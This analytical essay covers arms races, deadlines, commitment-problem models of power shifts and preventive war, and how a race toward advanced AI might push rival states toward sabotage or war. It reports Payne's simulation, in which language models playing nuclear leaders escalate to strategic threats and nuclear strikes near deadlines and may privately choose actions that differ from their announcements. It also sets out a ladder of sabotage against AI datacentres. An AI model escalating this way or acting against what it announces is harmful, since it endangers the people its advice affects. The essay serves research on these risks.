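Scholars of arms races have argued about a similar problem for decades. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation: Some New Evidence* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

Paul Diehl (1983) got a very different result in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual buildup became wars, and 10 of the 13 wars had no such buildup before them.

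Much of the disagreement between Wallace and Diehl came from how they counted wars. Wallace treated each pair of opposing states as a separate case, so a war of three great powers against two others could count as six confirmations of the theory. The two world wars therefore weighed heavily in his results. Diehl combined the pairs, which left far fewer wars. They also defined an arms race differently. Wallace multiplied the two states' rates of military growth, so very fast growth on one side could make up for slow growth on the other. Diehl required both sides to raise military spending by at least 8% a year over the three years before the dispute.

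Susan Sample (1997) tested the rival measures against each other in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*. She found that buildups made disputes more likely to escalate, though the link was much weaker than in Wallace's figures.

All these studies began with disputes and then looked back for an arms race, so they missed any race that never led to a dispute. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison's *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) instead began with a list of rival states and identified their arms races whether or not a dispute followed. It found that arms races were associated with a higher risk of both disputes and wars.

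The evidence now favours some connection between arms races and war, but the size of that connection depends heavily on how researchers code the data. The evidence still doesn't show which causes the other, because rivals that expect a war have good reason to arm. The studies also measure spending over several years, whereas a crisis buildup moves existing forces within weeks. The studies are therefore better evidence about long rivalries than about the danger of sending an army to a border during talks.

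### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Simulated crises can avoid the selection problem. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had pairs of language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. The three models used were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

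On every turn, both sides wrote an assessment of the crisis and a forecast of the other's next move. Each then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender, scored at −95, to a full nuclear attack on cities, scored at 1000. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. The side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side that got five points ahead won outright.

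Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns. If nobody had won by then, whoever held more territory won.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action score without | Average action score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

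GPT-5.2 changed the most. The median score of its highest-ranked action in each game rose from 175 (moving short-range nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning before doing so). The scores only rank the actions, so 900 is not five times as dangerous as 175.

Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline, and Gemini's average action hardly changed, so the deadlines seem to have made only GPT-5.2 more aggressive. Claude won fewer games under deadlines mainly because GPT-5.2 played differently. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline but lost all three games that had one.

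Part of the danger in these games came from surprise, because a rival's past behaviour became a poor guide as the deadline approached. In one 12-turn game, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 and wrote that GPT-5.2's failure to act on a recent nuclear threat suggested weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini also cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint shortly before losing to it. Human governments could also rely too much on a rival's past restraint, and historians could look for cases of this in their archives.

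### Did the deadline change GPT-5.2's behaviour?

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline. Its 12 games against other models are a very small sample, but chance is not the most likely explanation. If its six wins had been spread randomly across the 12 games, the probability of losing all four games without a deadline would have been about 3%.

A more serious problem is that Payne did not assign the deadlines separately from the stories. The games without a deadline were about keeping allies or about a rising power challenging a declining one. Two of the four stories with a deadline were much more alarming. In one, Payne told both sides in the prompt that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitating meant "total annihilation". In the other, defeat meant the imprisonment or execution of the government's leaders. A player might well escalate further in these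 two stories even without a deadline.

The less alarming deadline stories are better evidence. In one, a contest over mineral deposits, mining permits expired after 15 turns, and GPT-5.2's highest actions scored between 450 and 725. In the other, a standoff over a strategic territory, they scored between 850 and 950. In the games Payne lists as having no deadline, they scored between 125 and 450. Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained even in the first-strike story when deadlines were not enforced. That would be a much fairer comparison, but the paper's list of games without a deadline does not include the first-strike story, so it is hard to tell how many games the claim is based on.

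The most extreme results are the least informative about deadlines. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because of a rule that simulated accidents. Under this rule, any nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of being raised by one to three steps. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in the first-strike story and several limited nuclear strikes in the other game. The first-strike game ended on turn 5 of 15, long before the deadline. Gemini was the only model to choose full nuclear war deliberately, on turn 4 of the same story. The promise that the first striker would survive is a more likely cause of both outcomes in that story than the time limit.

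Payne suggests that training made GPT-5.2 cautious by default. Developers often train models on human ratings, which reward restrained answers, and he thinks the prospect of certain defeat could outweigh that caution. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, a rival can't retaliate after the last turn. On turn 15 of one contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It used a limited nuclear strike and won.

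As in the bargaining experiments, the deadline ends the game instead of starting a war, and the winner keeps everything. The simulation is therefore closer to the last hours before a ceasefire, when armies may try to seize ground they expect to keep. The two nuclear powers also have their forces from the first turn, so the games do not test whether a deadline is more dangerous during a buildup.

### From language models to governments

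Language models can be aggressive without any deadline. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) let models run several invented countries and found that they tended to escalate, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was described. If so, a model's strong reaction to the wording of a deadline may reflect how language models behave more than how cabinets would.

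Newer versions have already replaced the three models Payne tested, and there seems to be no published replication of the deadline result. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a nuclear crisis game for nine models in which only the language of the prompt varies. The story and the earlier moves stay the same, so any difference in the last decision must come from the language. It would not be difficult for researchers to test the deadline result in the same way, by adding or removing the deadline and keeping everything else the same.

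In the same study, the models' behaviour depended on the setting. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine would take part when the decision was a move in an academic game. A government that asked a model for advice might therefore see behaviour that differs from what the model did in either setting.

The main argument for deadlines is that people in bargaining experiments concede more when time is short. In Payne's 21 simulated games, the models never used any of their eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Even a well-designed test could not show a deadline producing a settlement if the models never conceded, though it could show a deadline making a crisis more violent.

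## Is a gradual shift of power less dangerous than a sudden one?

A state that expects its rival to grow stronger faces a deadline even if nobody has set one. Its chance of winning a war falls over time, and after some date it would do better to accept whatever peace the rival offers. If it is going to fight, it has to fight before then. Japan's shrinking oil stocks put its leaders in this position in 1941.

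The rising side gains from every delay, so the declining side has reason to suspect stalling even when its rival sincerely wants more time. To extend this deadline, the rising side would have to grow more slowly, not just announce a new date. It isn't clear whether slower growth would remove the danger or only postpone it.

### How much can the rising side offer?

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) describes two states that divide a stream of benefits, such as the revenue from a territory, in each period. Either state can go to war at any time to lock in an expected share of the whole stream, but war destroys some of the benefits. Neither state can commit to a future division.

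To prevent a war, the rising state must give the declining state at least as much as the declining state could get by fighting now. It can hand over everything the territory yields this period and promise a share of later revenue. That share is limited because, once the rising state is strong, it will not accept less than it could then win by force. If the two offers together are worth less to the declining state than war, it attacks. Powell's general rule is that war follows when power shifts by more in one period than the bargaining surplus, as in Tarar's model of mobilisation.

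Suppose all revenue from now on is worth 1, and both states value revenue next period at 0.95 times the same amount now. This period's revenue is then worth 0.05 and all later revenue 0.95. War costs each side 0.1. The rising state's chance of winning is 0.4 today and will eventually be 0.8. The declining state's chance of winning today is therefore 0.6, so war today is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it.

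If the whole shift happens in one period, the rising state can get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting next period, so from then on it will leave its rival no more than 0.3. At best, peace gives the declining state all of this period's revenue (0.05) and 0.3 of everything later (0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285). That comes to about 0.34, so the declining state fights.

For a slower shift, the calculation runs backwards from the end. Let $W_t$ be what the rising state would get by fighting in period $t$, and $V_t$ the least it will accept at that point. It will give up all of one period's revenue if its prospects next period are good enough, so

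$$V_t = \max(W_t,\; 0.95\,V_{t+1})$$

and the declining state can get at most $1 - V_t$.

If the shift takes four periods, the rising state's chance of winning goes up by 0.1 each period. The least it will accept is 0.7 at the end of the shift, 0.665 one period earlier, then 0.632, 0.600 and, today, 0.570. That leaves 0.43 for the declining state, which still prefers war. If the shift takes eight periods, the rising state will accept 0.464 today. That leaves 0.54 for the declining state, and both prefer that division to fighting. The shortest peaceful shift in this example takes seven periods.

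In the four-period shift, the declining state's deadline for gaining by war falls after about one period, when three-quarters of the shift is still to come. War is worth 0.50 to it today and peace at most 0.43. One period later, each is worth about 0.40. After two periods, war is worth 0.30 and peace 0.37, so the declining state would rather give in.

### Small steps towards a large change

Powell's rule correctly predicts an attack when the shift takes one period. By waiting that period, the rising state improves its prospects from 0.3 to 0.665, a gain of 0.365, which exceeds the bargaining surplus of 0.2. When the shift takes four periods, the largest gain in any one period is only 0.08, so the rule does not predict an attack, but the declining state still attacks.

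Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, analyses shifts that play out over any number of periods and finds that they lead to war under a broader set of conditions than Powell's. A slow shift can be dangerous if it is persistent, because the declining state considers where the shift will end as well as the next step. This is consistent with Powell, whose condition is sufficient for war but not necessary.

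Dividing the same shift into smaller steps therefore does not help preserve peace. If each period in the example is a year, the four-year shift could happen in 48 monthly steps of less than 0.01 each. The declining state would still get at most 0.43 from peace, because it would reach the same weak position in the same four years. Peace is easier to preserve if the shift ends later or is smaller in total.

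The table shows the most that peace can be worth to the declining state. War today is worth 0.50 to that state, so the state attacks wherever the value in the table is below 0.50.

| Rising state's final chance of winning | Shift takes one period | Four periods | Eight periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

In this example, a rise to 0.6 is peaceful even if it happens all at once, while a rise to 0.7 is peaceful over four periods but not over one. A government that worries about frightening its rival can therefore either grow more slowly or limit how far it grows. Here, stopping at 0.6 keeps the peace about as well as spreading a rise to 0.7 over four periods.

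Krainin also finds that a shift may cause war only after a delay. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning will stay at 0.4 for ten years and then jump to 0.8. In the tenth year, the declining state faces the same choice as in the one-period example, and it attacks. Before then, neither side gains by fighting, because they can wait and collect another year of revenue first. The rising state could try to win goodwill by handing over all the revenue in the early years. But by the tenth year those payments are in the past, and the declining state still does better by attacking. Long warning therefore doesn't make a sudden jump safe, and peace during the first nine years isn't evidence that it will last.

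### What a peaceful slow shift requires

The eight-period shift is peaceful only if the declining state takes all the revenue for those eight periods, which is how it gets its 0.54. Its rival would take nothing while growing stronger every year, and few governments could persuade their own public to accept that. If the declining state received 70% of the revenue during the shift, the shift would have to take fourteen periods to be peaceful.

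Making the shift gradual also does less to prevent war when states care more about the future, because the declining state gives more weight to the periods in which it will be weak. If both states valued next period's revenue at 0.99 of this period's, the eight-period shift would leave the declining state with only 0.35, and the shift would have to take 34 periods to be peaceful. Caring about the future is usually thought to favor peace, since states that expect to meet again have more reason to cooperate.

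Powell adds that in a long rivalry, states have to keep paying for the forces that deter an attack, and they may go to war to try to remove the threat rather than pay indefinitely. If deterring its rival cost the declining state 0.05 over the eight-period shift, peace would be worth 0.49 to it and it would fight. A slow shift might therefore lead to war because of the arms race it sets off, even if the shift alone would not.

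### Does patience cause fights in the laboratory?

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested the claim about patience. One player offered the other a share of a prize. If the second player refused, both paid a fifth of one round's prize, and a lottery gave one of them the whole prize in every round for the rest of the game. The first player's chance of winning the lottery was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in every later round, so the second player's position would get much worse after the first round.

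After each round, the game continued with probability 0.7 for one set of 36 students and 0.3 for another, with everything else the same. In theory, players in the longer game (0.7) should refuse every first offer, while those in the shorter game (0.3) should settle on an offer of 0.73.

The students played the series of matches twice. In the second series, they refused 63% of first offers in the long game and 51% in the short game, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance. But many offers in the short game were too low to be worth accepting. Among offers of at least 0.7, the difference was much clearer, with 61% refused in the long game and 35% in the short game. In the first series, the overall refusal rates were almost identical, so the students seem to have needed practice before they thought about the coming shift.

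The result supports the commitment problem as an explanation of costly fights, though the students often departed from the theory's predictions. In the short game they refused a third of generous offers for no strategic reason, and in the long game many accepted offers they should have turned down. Tingley also kept the speed and size of the shift constant. Abbink and colleagues varied the size in their preventive war experiment, but neither study compared a large shift in one step with an equally large one spread over many rounds. The claim that a gradual shift is less dangerous therefore still depends mainly on the models.

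### When concessions shift the balance

In the cases so far, the rising state grows stronger whatever the two sides agree. But sometimes the agreement itself changes the balance of power, because the thing in dispute is a source of military strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. A state asked to give up such territory might expect one concession to lead to another until nothing is left, and so decide to fight at the start.

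*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) shows that this reasoning is incomplete. In the model, one state demands territory each period, and the other either gives it up or goes to war. New territory makes its owner stronger starting in the next period. If a small gain in territory always brings only a small gain in strength, the two states never fight.

Suppose each state holds half the territory and has a chance of winning equal to its share. As before, war costs 0.1 and next period counts for 0.95 of this one. Fighting now is worth 0.4 to the threatened state. If it gives up 0.005 instead, it enjoys the remaining 0.495 for a period, which is worth about 0.025, and can still fight next period for 0.395, worth about 0.375 today. The total is 0.4, the same as fighting now, so it has no reason to fight over a demand that small. The other state makes the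 same demand every period, and after ten periods it has taken a tenth of what its neighbour began with.

If territory adds little to a state's strength, the concessions stop at a stable and roughly equal division. If it adds a lot, the weaker state loses all or nearly all of its territory, and in the end it would rather cease to exist than fight a hopeless war. Gradual change prevents war in this model, but it doesn't protect the weaker state, which might not think the peace worth having.

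War can return when military strength shifts in jumps rather than gradually. A mountain pass or a river crossing may be worth far more to an army than the land on either side, and a state may fight to keep it even though it would have given up an ordinary strip of the same size. A state may also fight if territory can only change hands in large pieces, because then no demand is small enough to be worth accepting. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can bring war if the states are patient enough. Powell points out that this happens because the losses from war become trivial next to an endless future. If war instead destroys a fifth of all the benefits, the chance of winning has to jump by at least 0.25 to make war certain, and few single ridges or rivers change it that much.

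The concessions to Germany in the 1930s look like a gradual shift of power, yet they ended in war. Powell explains that Britain didn't know at first how much Hitler wanted. In 1938 the head of the Foreign Office could still believe that taking Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia might not be the first step in an expansion eastwards. By August 1939 Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. The small steps had given Britain time to learn that it would rather fight than meet Hitler's full demand.

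### Shifts that a rival cannot see

In these models both sides can see the shift coming. Alexandre Debs and Monteiro consider what happens when they can't in *Known Unknowns* (2014), an article Monteiro summarises in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* They argue that economic growth rarely shifts power both far and fast. Most large, rapid shifts come from a government's decision to invest in arms, which it could choose not to make.

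Suppose two states divide revenue 60–40, in line with their chances of winning a war, and the weaker one can start a weapons programme that would raise its chance from 0.4 to 0.8 next period. If its rival sees the programme begin, it will attack, and the weaker state will get 0.3 from war instead of its current 0.4. The weaker state therefore doesn't start the programme, and there is no war. Debs and Monteiro find that peace always prevails when such investments are perfectly visible.

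If the programme can be kept secret, the weaker state is tempted to start one, since it would get about 0.69 by succeeding undetected. Its rival has to guess whether a programme exists. War is worth 0.5 to the rival either way, while peace is worth 0.6 without a programme and about 0.32 with one, so the rival will attack if it thinks the chance of a secret programme is above about 0.35. It may therefore attack a state that has built nothing, which that state may find hard to prove.

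Inspections could prevent such wars, but only if the shift in power comes from a choice they might deter. They would do little about a shift caused by a growing population or economy, because a state can hardly stop growing to reassure its neighbours. Even visible military investment doesn't always end as Debs and Monteiro predict. Before 1914, Russia continued its army reforms and railway building although German leaders knew about them and feared the result. Russia's leaders may have thought Germany would not attack over a programme that would take years to finish.

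### What the historical record can show

The theory is about what leaders expect, but most datasets record only how strong states were at the time. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (Bell and Johnson, 2015) uses a statistical model to predict each state's future power and substitutes these predictions for leaders' expectations. When a state's expected future chance of winning was higher, another state was more likely to start a war against it.

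This finding is good evidence that expected shifts matter, because it doesn't depend on hindsight about who grew stronger. But leaders may not have expected what the model predicts. A state with good prospects may also behave more aggressively and provoke its neighbours, which would produce the same pattern without any preventive motive. And the finding is about how strong a state was likely to become, so it can't show whether rising slowly to a given level was safer than rising quickly.

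The starting point seems to matter too. Schub's *Unfair Fights* studied states whose rivals were pursuing nuclear weapons and found the greatest risk where a dominant power faced a weak but rising one. Scholars have long worried most about a later period, when the rising state draws level. The earlier example fits Schub's finding. Over eight periods, a rise from 0.4 to 0.8 is peaceful, but an equal rise from 0.1 to 0.5 leads to war, because war today is worth 0.8 to the dominant state and the best possible peace only about 0.73. A state that could win almost everything now gains little from a few more years of favourable terms. Schub also gives other reasons, including the special appeal of a nearly certain victory.

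*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) looks instead at how the declining state planned to fight, using twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. It argues that war is likely when the declining state's army plans a war of manoeuvre, which aims to win by rapid movement, and that the shift passes peacefully when the army plans to wear the enemy down. This fits the bargaining models, because a quick victory costs less. If war cost the declining state 0.2 instead of 0.1, fighting would be worth 0.4 to it, and the four-period shift in the example would be peaceful. Germany's 1914 plan was clearly one of manoeuvre. However, twelve cases are too few to separate the effect of strategy from other causes, and a government that wants war may choose its army's strategy for that purpose.

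Historians also disagree about which wars were preventive. In *Putin's Preventive War*, Posen (2025) argues that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was consistent with the preventive motive, and groups it with Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. But Reiter counted China's intervention as preemptive. China could have feared both an imminent attack and an American army stationed permanently on its border, and a slower shift of power would have eased only the second fear.

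## Could the approach of advanced AI act as a deadline for rival states?

Some researchers expect AI to shift power further and faster than railways or oil supplies did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of it. The first state to build either might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states and stay dominant. A rival's last chance to bargain or strike would then come just before that state succeeded.

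In the power-shift model, a declining state can keep whatever its rival would not fight to take, but if the rival gains a decisive advantage, the declining state can keep nothing. Suppose states A and B are equally likely to win a war today, this year's revenue is worth 0.05 of all revenue from now on, and next year A will be able to take everything at no cost. The most A can give B is this year's revenue, so peace is worth at most 0.05 to B. War today is worth 0.5 minus its cost. B would therefore fight even if war cost it 0.4, four times as much as in the earlier examples.

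B could face a deadline even if it doesn't believe that A is hostile. A might share its new wealth generously, and B might much prefer that to a war. But nobody could punish A for changing its mind, so B would depend on the goodwill of every later government of A. B would also have to guess how much time it had left, because satellites can show the size of a datacentre but not what its chips are computing.

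The US think tank CNAS (2026) treats the period when one state is close to reaching AGI as a separate phase of the US-China rivalry. It adds that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually and its arrival can't be observed.

### Sabotage as a form of deterrence

B could lose more in a war between nuclear powers than everything it was fighting over, so it has good reason to look for a response short of war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that B would choose sabotage. B would want to stop a rival's superintelligence project because B's survival would be under threat either from the rival, if it kept control of the AI, or from the AI itself, if it didn't. Because every major power can expect this response, none should dare to bid openly for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after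 nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

They worry most about AI that does AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a rival that noticed late might have only months to respond.

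Hendrycks and colleagues sketch an escalation ladder for sabotage. The first step is spying on the messages of a rival's AI developers. The second is covert attacks that steal a model, spoil its training or make chips fail more often. The third is open cyberattacks on datacentres or their power plants, and the fourth is physical attacks on the same targets. The last step widens the conflict to many datacentres at once or to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also suggest building datacentres far from cities and opening them to inspection.

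Hendrycks and colleagues think defending datacentres is impractical. Putting a large datacentre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. Starting to bury datacentres would also create an earlier deadline, because a rival would have a reason to attack before the work was finished, perhaps years before any superintelligence existed. They recommend formal understandings not to build such defences, on the model of the 1972 treaty that limited missile defence.

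Nuclear deterrence works because a state that suffers a first strike can still destroy the attacker. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a state that loses its AI project to sabotage can retaliate only if its own means of sabotage survive, and meanwhile its rival may have taken the lead. If both sides' datacentres are easy to disable, each may gain by acting first, which makes a crisis unstable.

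Covert sabotage is also an awkward way to deter a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide an attack, but a government that blames the damage on a software fault learns nothing about its rival's resolve. Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) raises the related problem that a victim can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify.

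### Would the fear of a shared disaster stop the race?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that could each deploy AGI before it is safe. "Preemption" here means deploying first, not attacking the other state. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the AGI is safe, $V$ its value to the winner, $D$ the damage that a disaster would do to each state, and $I$ the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, going first is worth

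$$\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

and letting the rival go first is worth

$$-(1-\pi)D$$

The expected damage is the same in both, so it cancels out. Each state prefers to go first whenever $\pi V$ is greater than $I$, however terrible the disaster.

Suppose the AGI has a 0.8 chance of being safe and is worth 20 if it is. A disaster would reduce each side's payoff by 100, and deploying the AGI would reduce the deployer's payoff by 4. Going first is worth 16 − 20 − 4 = −8 and letting the rival go first is worth −20, so each state would rather go first even though it expects a net loss. The AGI would have to be worth 30 for a state to break even by deploying it, but each state prefers to go first once the AGI is worth more than 5. Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens the gap. If it reduced each side's payoff by 200 instead of 100, the upper value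 would rise to 55 while the lower one stayed at 5.

This result depends on the rival being certain to deploy if the first state waits. If the rival might also hold back, waiting could avoid the disaster. In the example, going first is better only if the chance that the rival will deploy is above 0.4. That threshold rises to 0.7 if the disaster would mean a loss of 200. So a worse disaster does encourage restraint, as long as each side thinks the other might wait.

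Tan acknowledges the assumption and contrasts the paper with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, a US research organisation. In Tan's summary of that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the model describes the choice before a race begins, whereas once a race is under way each side expects the other to accelerate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement is mostly about whether either government would still believe that the other might stop. This resembles the earlier problem of two states that both prefer peace but attack out of fear of each other.

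The race gets worse when a state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it thinks its AGI has a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's only 0.7, then letting the rival go first raises the risk of an unsafe AGI from 0.2 to 0.3, and the expected damage with it. The state would then rather deploy first than let the rival do so, even if the AGI were worth nothing to it.

States in Tan's model can't sabotage each other. If they could, the size of the disaster would matter a great deal. Suppose one state expects its rival to deploy, and can launch an attack that lowers its own payoff by 2 and either stops the rival for good or fails, with no retaliation. If the disaster would lower the state's payoff by 100, attacking is better than going first only if the attack has more than a 70% chance of working. If the disaster would lower it by 200, a 35% chance is enough. So in a race where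 neither side expects the other to wait, fear of the disaster doesn't slow the race but makes even unreliable sabotage attractive.

### Is a decisive advantage attainable?

James Fearon, whose bargaining models explain why a sudden shift of power can cause war, doubts that AGI would bring such a shift. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI is very unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An enormous number of things would have to go right for a first strike to succeed, and the attacker could not test it realistically beforehand. The defender also has many possible countermeasures, some of which need no AGI of its own. It can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks and make random choices that no intelligence can predict. If missile defences became perfect, it could try smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's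 cities, as smugglers already do with drugs. Even a state with swarms of AI-controlled drones could not safely invade an opponent that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Fearon admits he has no answer if AGI could brainwash a country's leaders. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that people speculating about what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a fair warning against certainty, but not a reason to expect the attacker's AI to win. Fearon is still convincing on at least the narrower point that a government could hardly be sure of disarming its rival in a single strike.

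A state might gain a large advantage without overturning nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which overturns deterrence, from "subnuclear dominance", which leaves it in place but lets one state overpower others in every other way, for example by wrecking their infrastructure through cyberattacks. Under subnuclear dominance, a nuclear-armed rival could probably still resist demands that threatened its survival. In the earlier example, peace would then be worth much more than 0.05 to B, and B would have much less reason to fight.

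Other doubts concern how long a lead would last and what it would depend on. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would soon erase it. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* expects a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies, rather than a sprint to a finish line.

### Would leaders believe in it?

Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, so a state might attack because it fears a rival will gain an advantage, even if no state could really gain it. But Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it, and think this complacency may make preventive war less likely.

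Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that, in a RAND exercise, participants' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. Because participants were playing out a scenario, the exercise is weak evidence of how willing a cabinet would be to risk a real war.

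Leaders' recent statements are hard to interpret. President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He also now calls AI "super intelligence", but he uses that term for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. His use of the term therefore doesn't imply that he expects one country to dominate the rest soon.

### Would an attack be worth the risk?

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper on preventive attack. They also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. Bombing a datacentre would destroy chips, but copies of the model might survive elsewhere and the researchers would still know how to train another. The attacker might have to strike repeatedly, against an opponent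 now expecting it.

History partly supports this scepticism. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. Israel and the United States did bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

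The case for expecting an attack is that leaders have sometimes accepted a risk of nuclear war to avoid a smaller loss, as Kennedy did over Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

How much risk a government would accept depends heavily on how sure it is that its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. Suppose B's attack on A's project has an even chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, both sides stay equal and B keeps 0.5. If it fails and A gets its advantage, B has 0.05. A nuclear war would be worth −2 to B, since it would destroy far more than the stakes of the dispute. If B is certain that A is about to gain the advantage, it should attack as long as the chance of nuclear war is below about 10%. If B thinks the chance of A gaining the advantage is only one in five, the acceptable risk falls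 to below 2%. A deliberate attack on the datacentres of a nuclear power would surely look riskier than that to most governments, while a covert cyberattack might not.

### What takes the place of the army?

Mobilisation was most dangerous when it gave a state a temporary advantage and its army could not stay ready for long. Preparations for AI rivalry can mostly be sustained for much longer.

| Preparation | Cost of keeping it ready | What might make waiting costly |
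|---|---|---|
| Computing clusters | Low, because they can earn money in the meantime | Chips become outdated |
| Export controls | Lost sales and possible retaliation | The rival learns to make its own chips |
| Secrecy | Slower research and less trust abroad | A spy or a leak |
| Means of sabotage | Probably low | The target closes the way in |

A cluster of AI chips can serve paying customers until a government needs it, so its owner doesn't face a date like the end of October by which to use it or give it up. But clusters also produce the shift of power, so building them may frighten a rival much as Russia's railways frightened Germany before 1914. A rival can't tell from outside whether a new cluster is meant for business or for a bid for dominance.

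Export controls look more like the American oil embargo of 1941, because they are meant to leave the other side worse off the longer it waits. The comparison is limited because Japan used up its oil, whereas China keeps the chips it has. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips, and conceded that China would make its own if it could not buy them. Such controls slow China down without setting a date by which it must act.

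Sabotage is the closest parallel to an army that can't stay in the field, because many cyberattacks depend on a flaw the target hasn't found and stop working once the target repairs it. Suppose a state has a 70% chance of stopping its rival's project today, and each month there is a 10% chance that the rival discovers the flaw. After six months, the state's chance of success has fallen to about 37%. It therefore has a reason to use its access early, even if that access costs almost nothing to maintain, and it can't reveal the access to its rival as a warning without losing it.

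AI could also add a motive for war to a dispute that already involves armies. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to escalate into war. Keeping troops and ships ready during such a crisis would be expensive, as it usually is.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

By 24 September 2026, the US and Chinese governments had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Another exchange was due by November.

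US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the aims on 10 November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) adds that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

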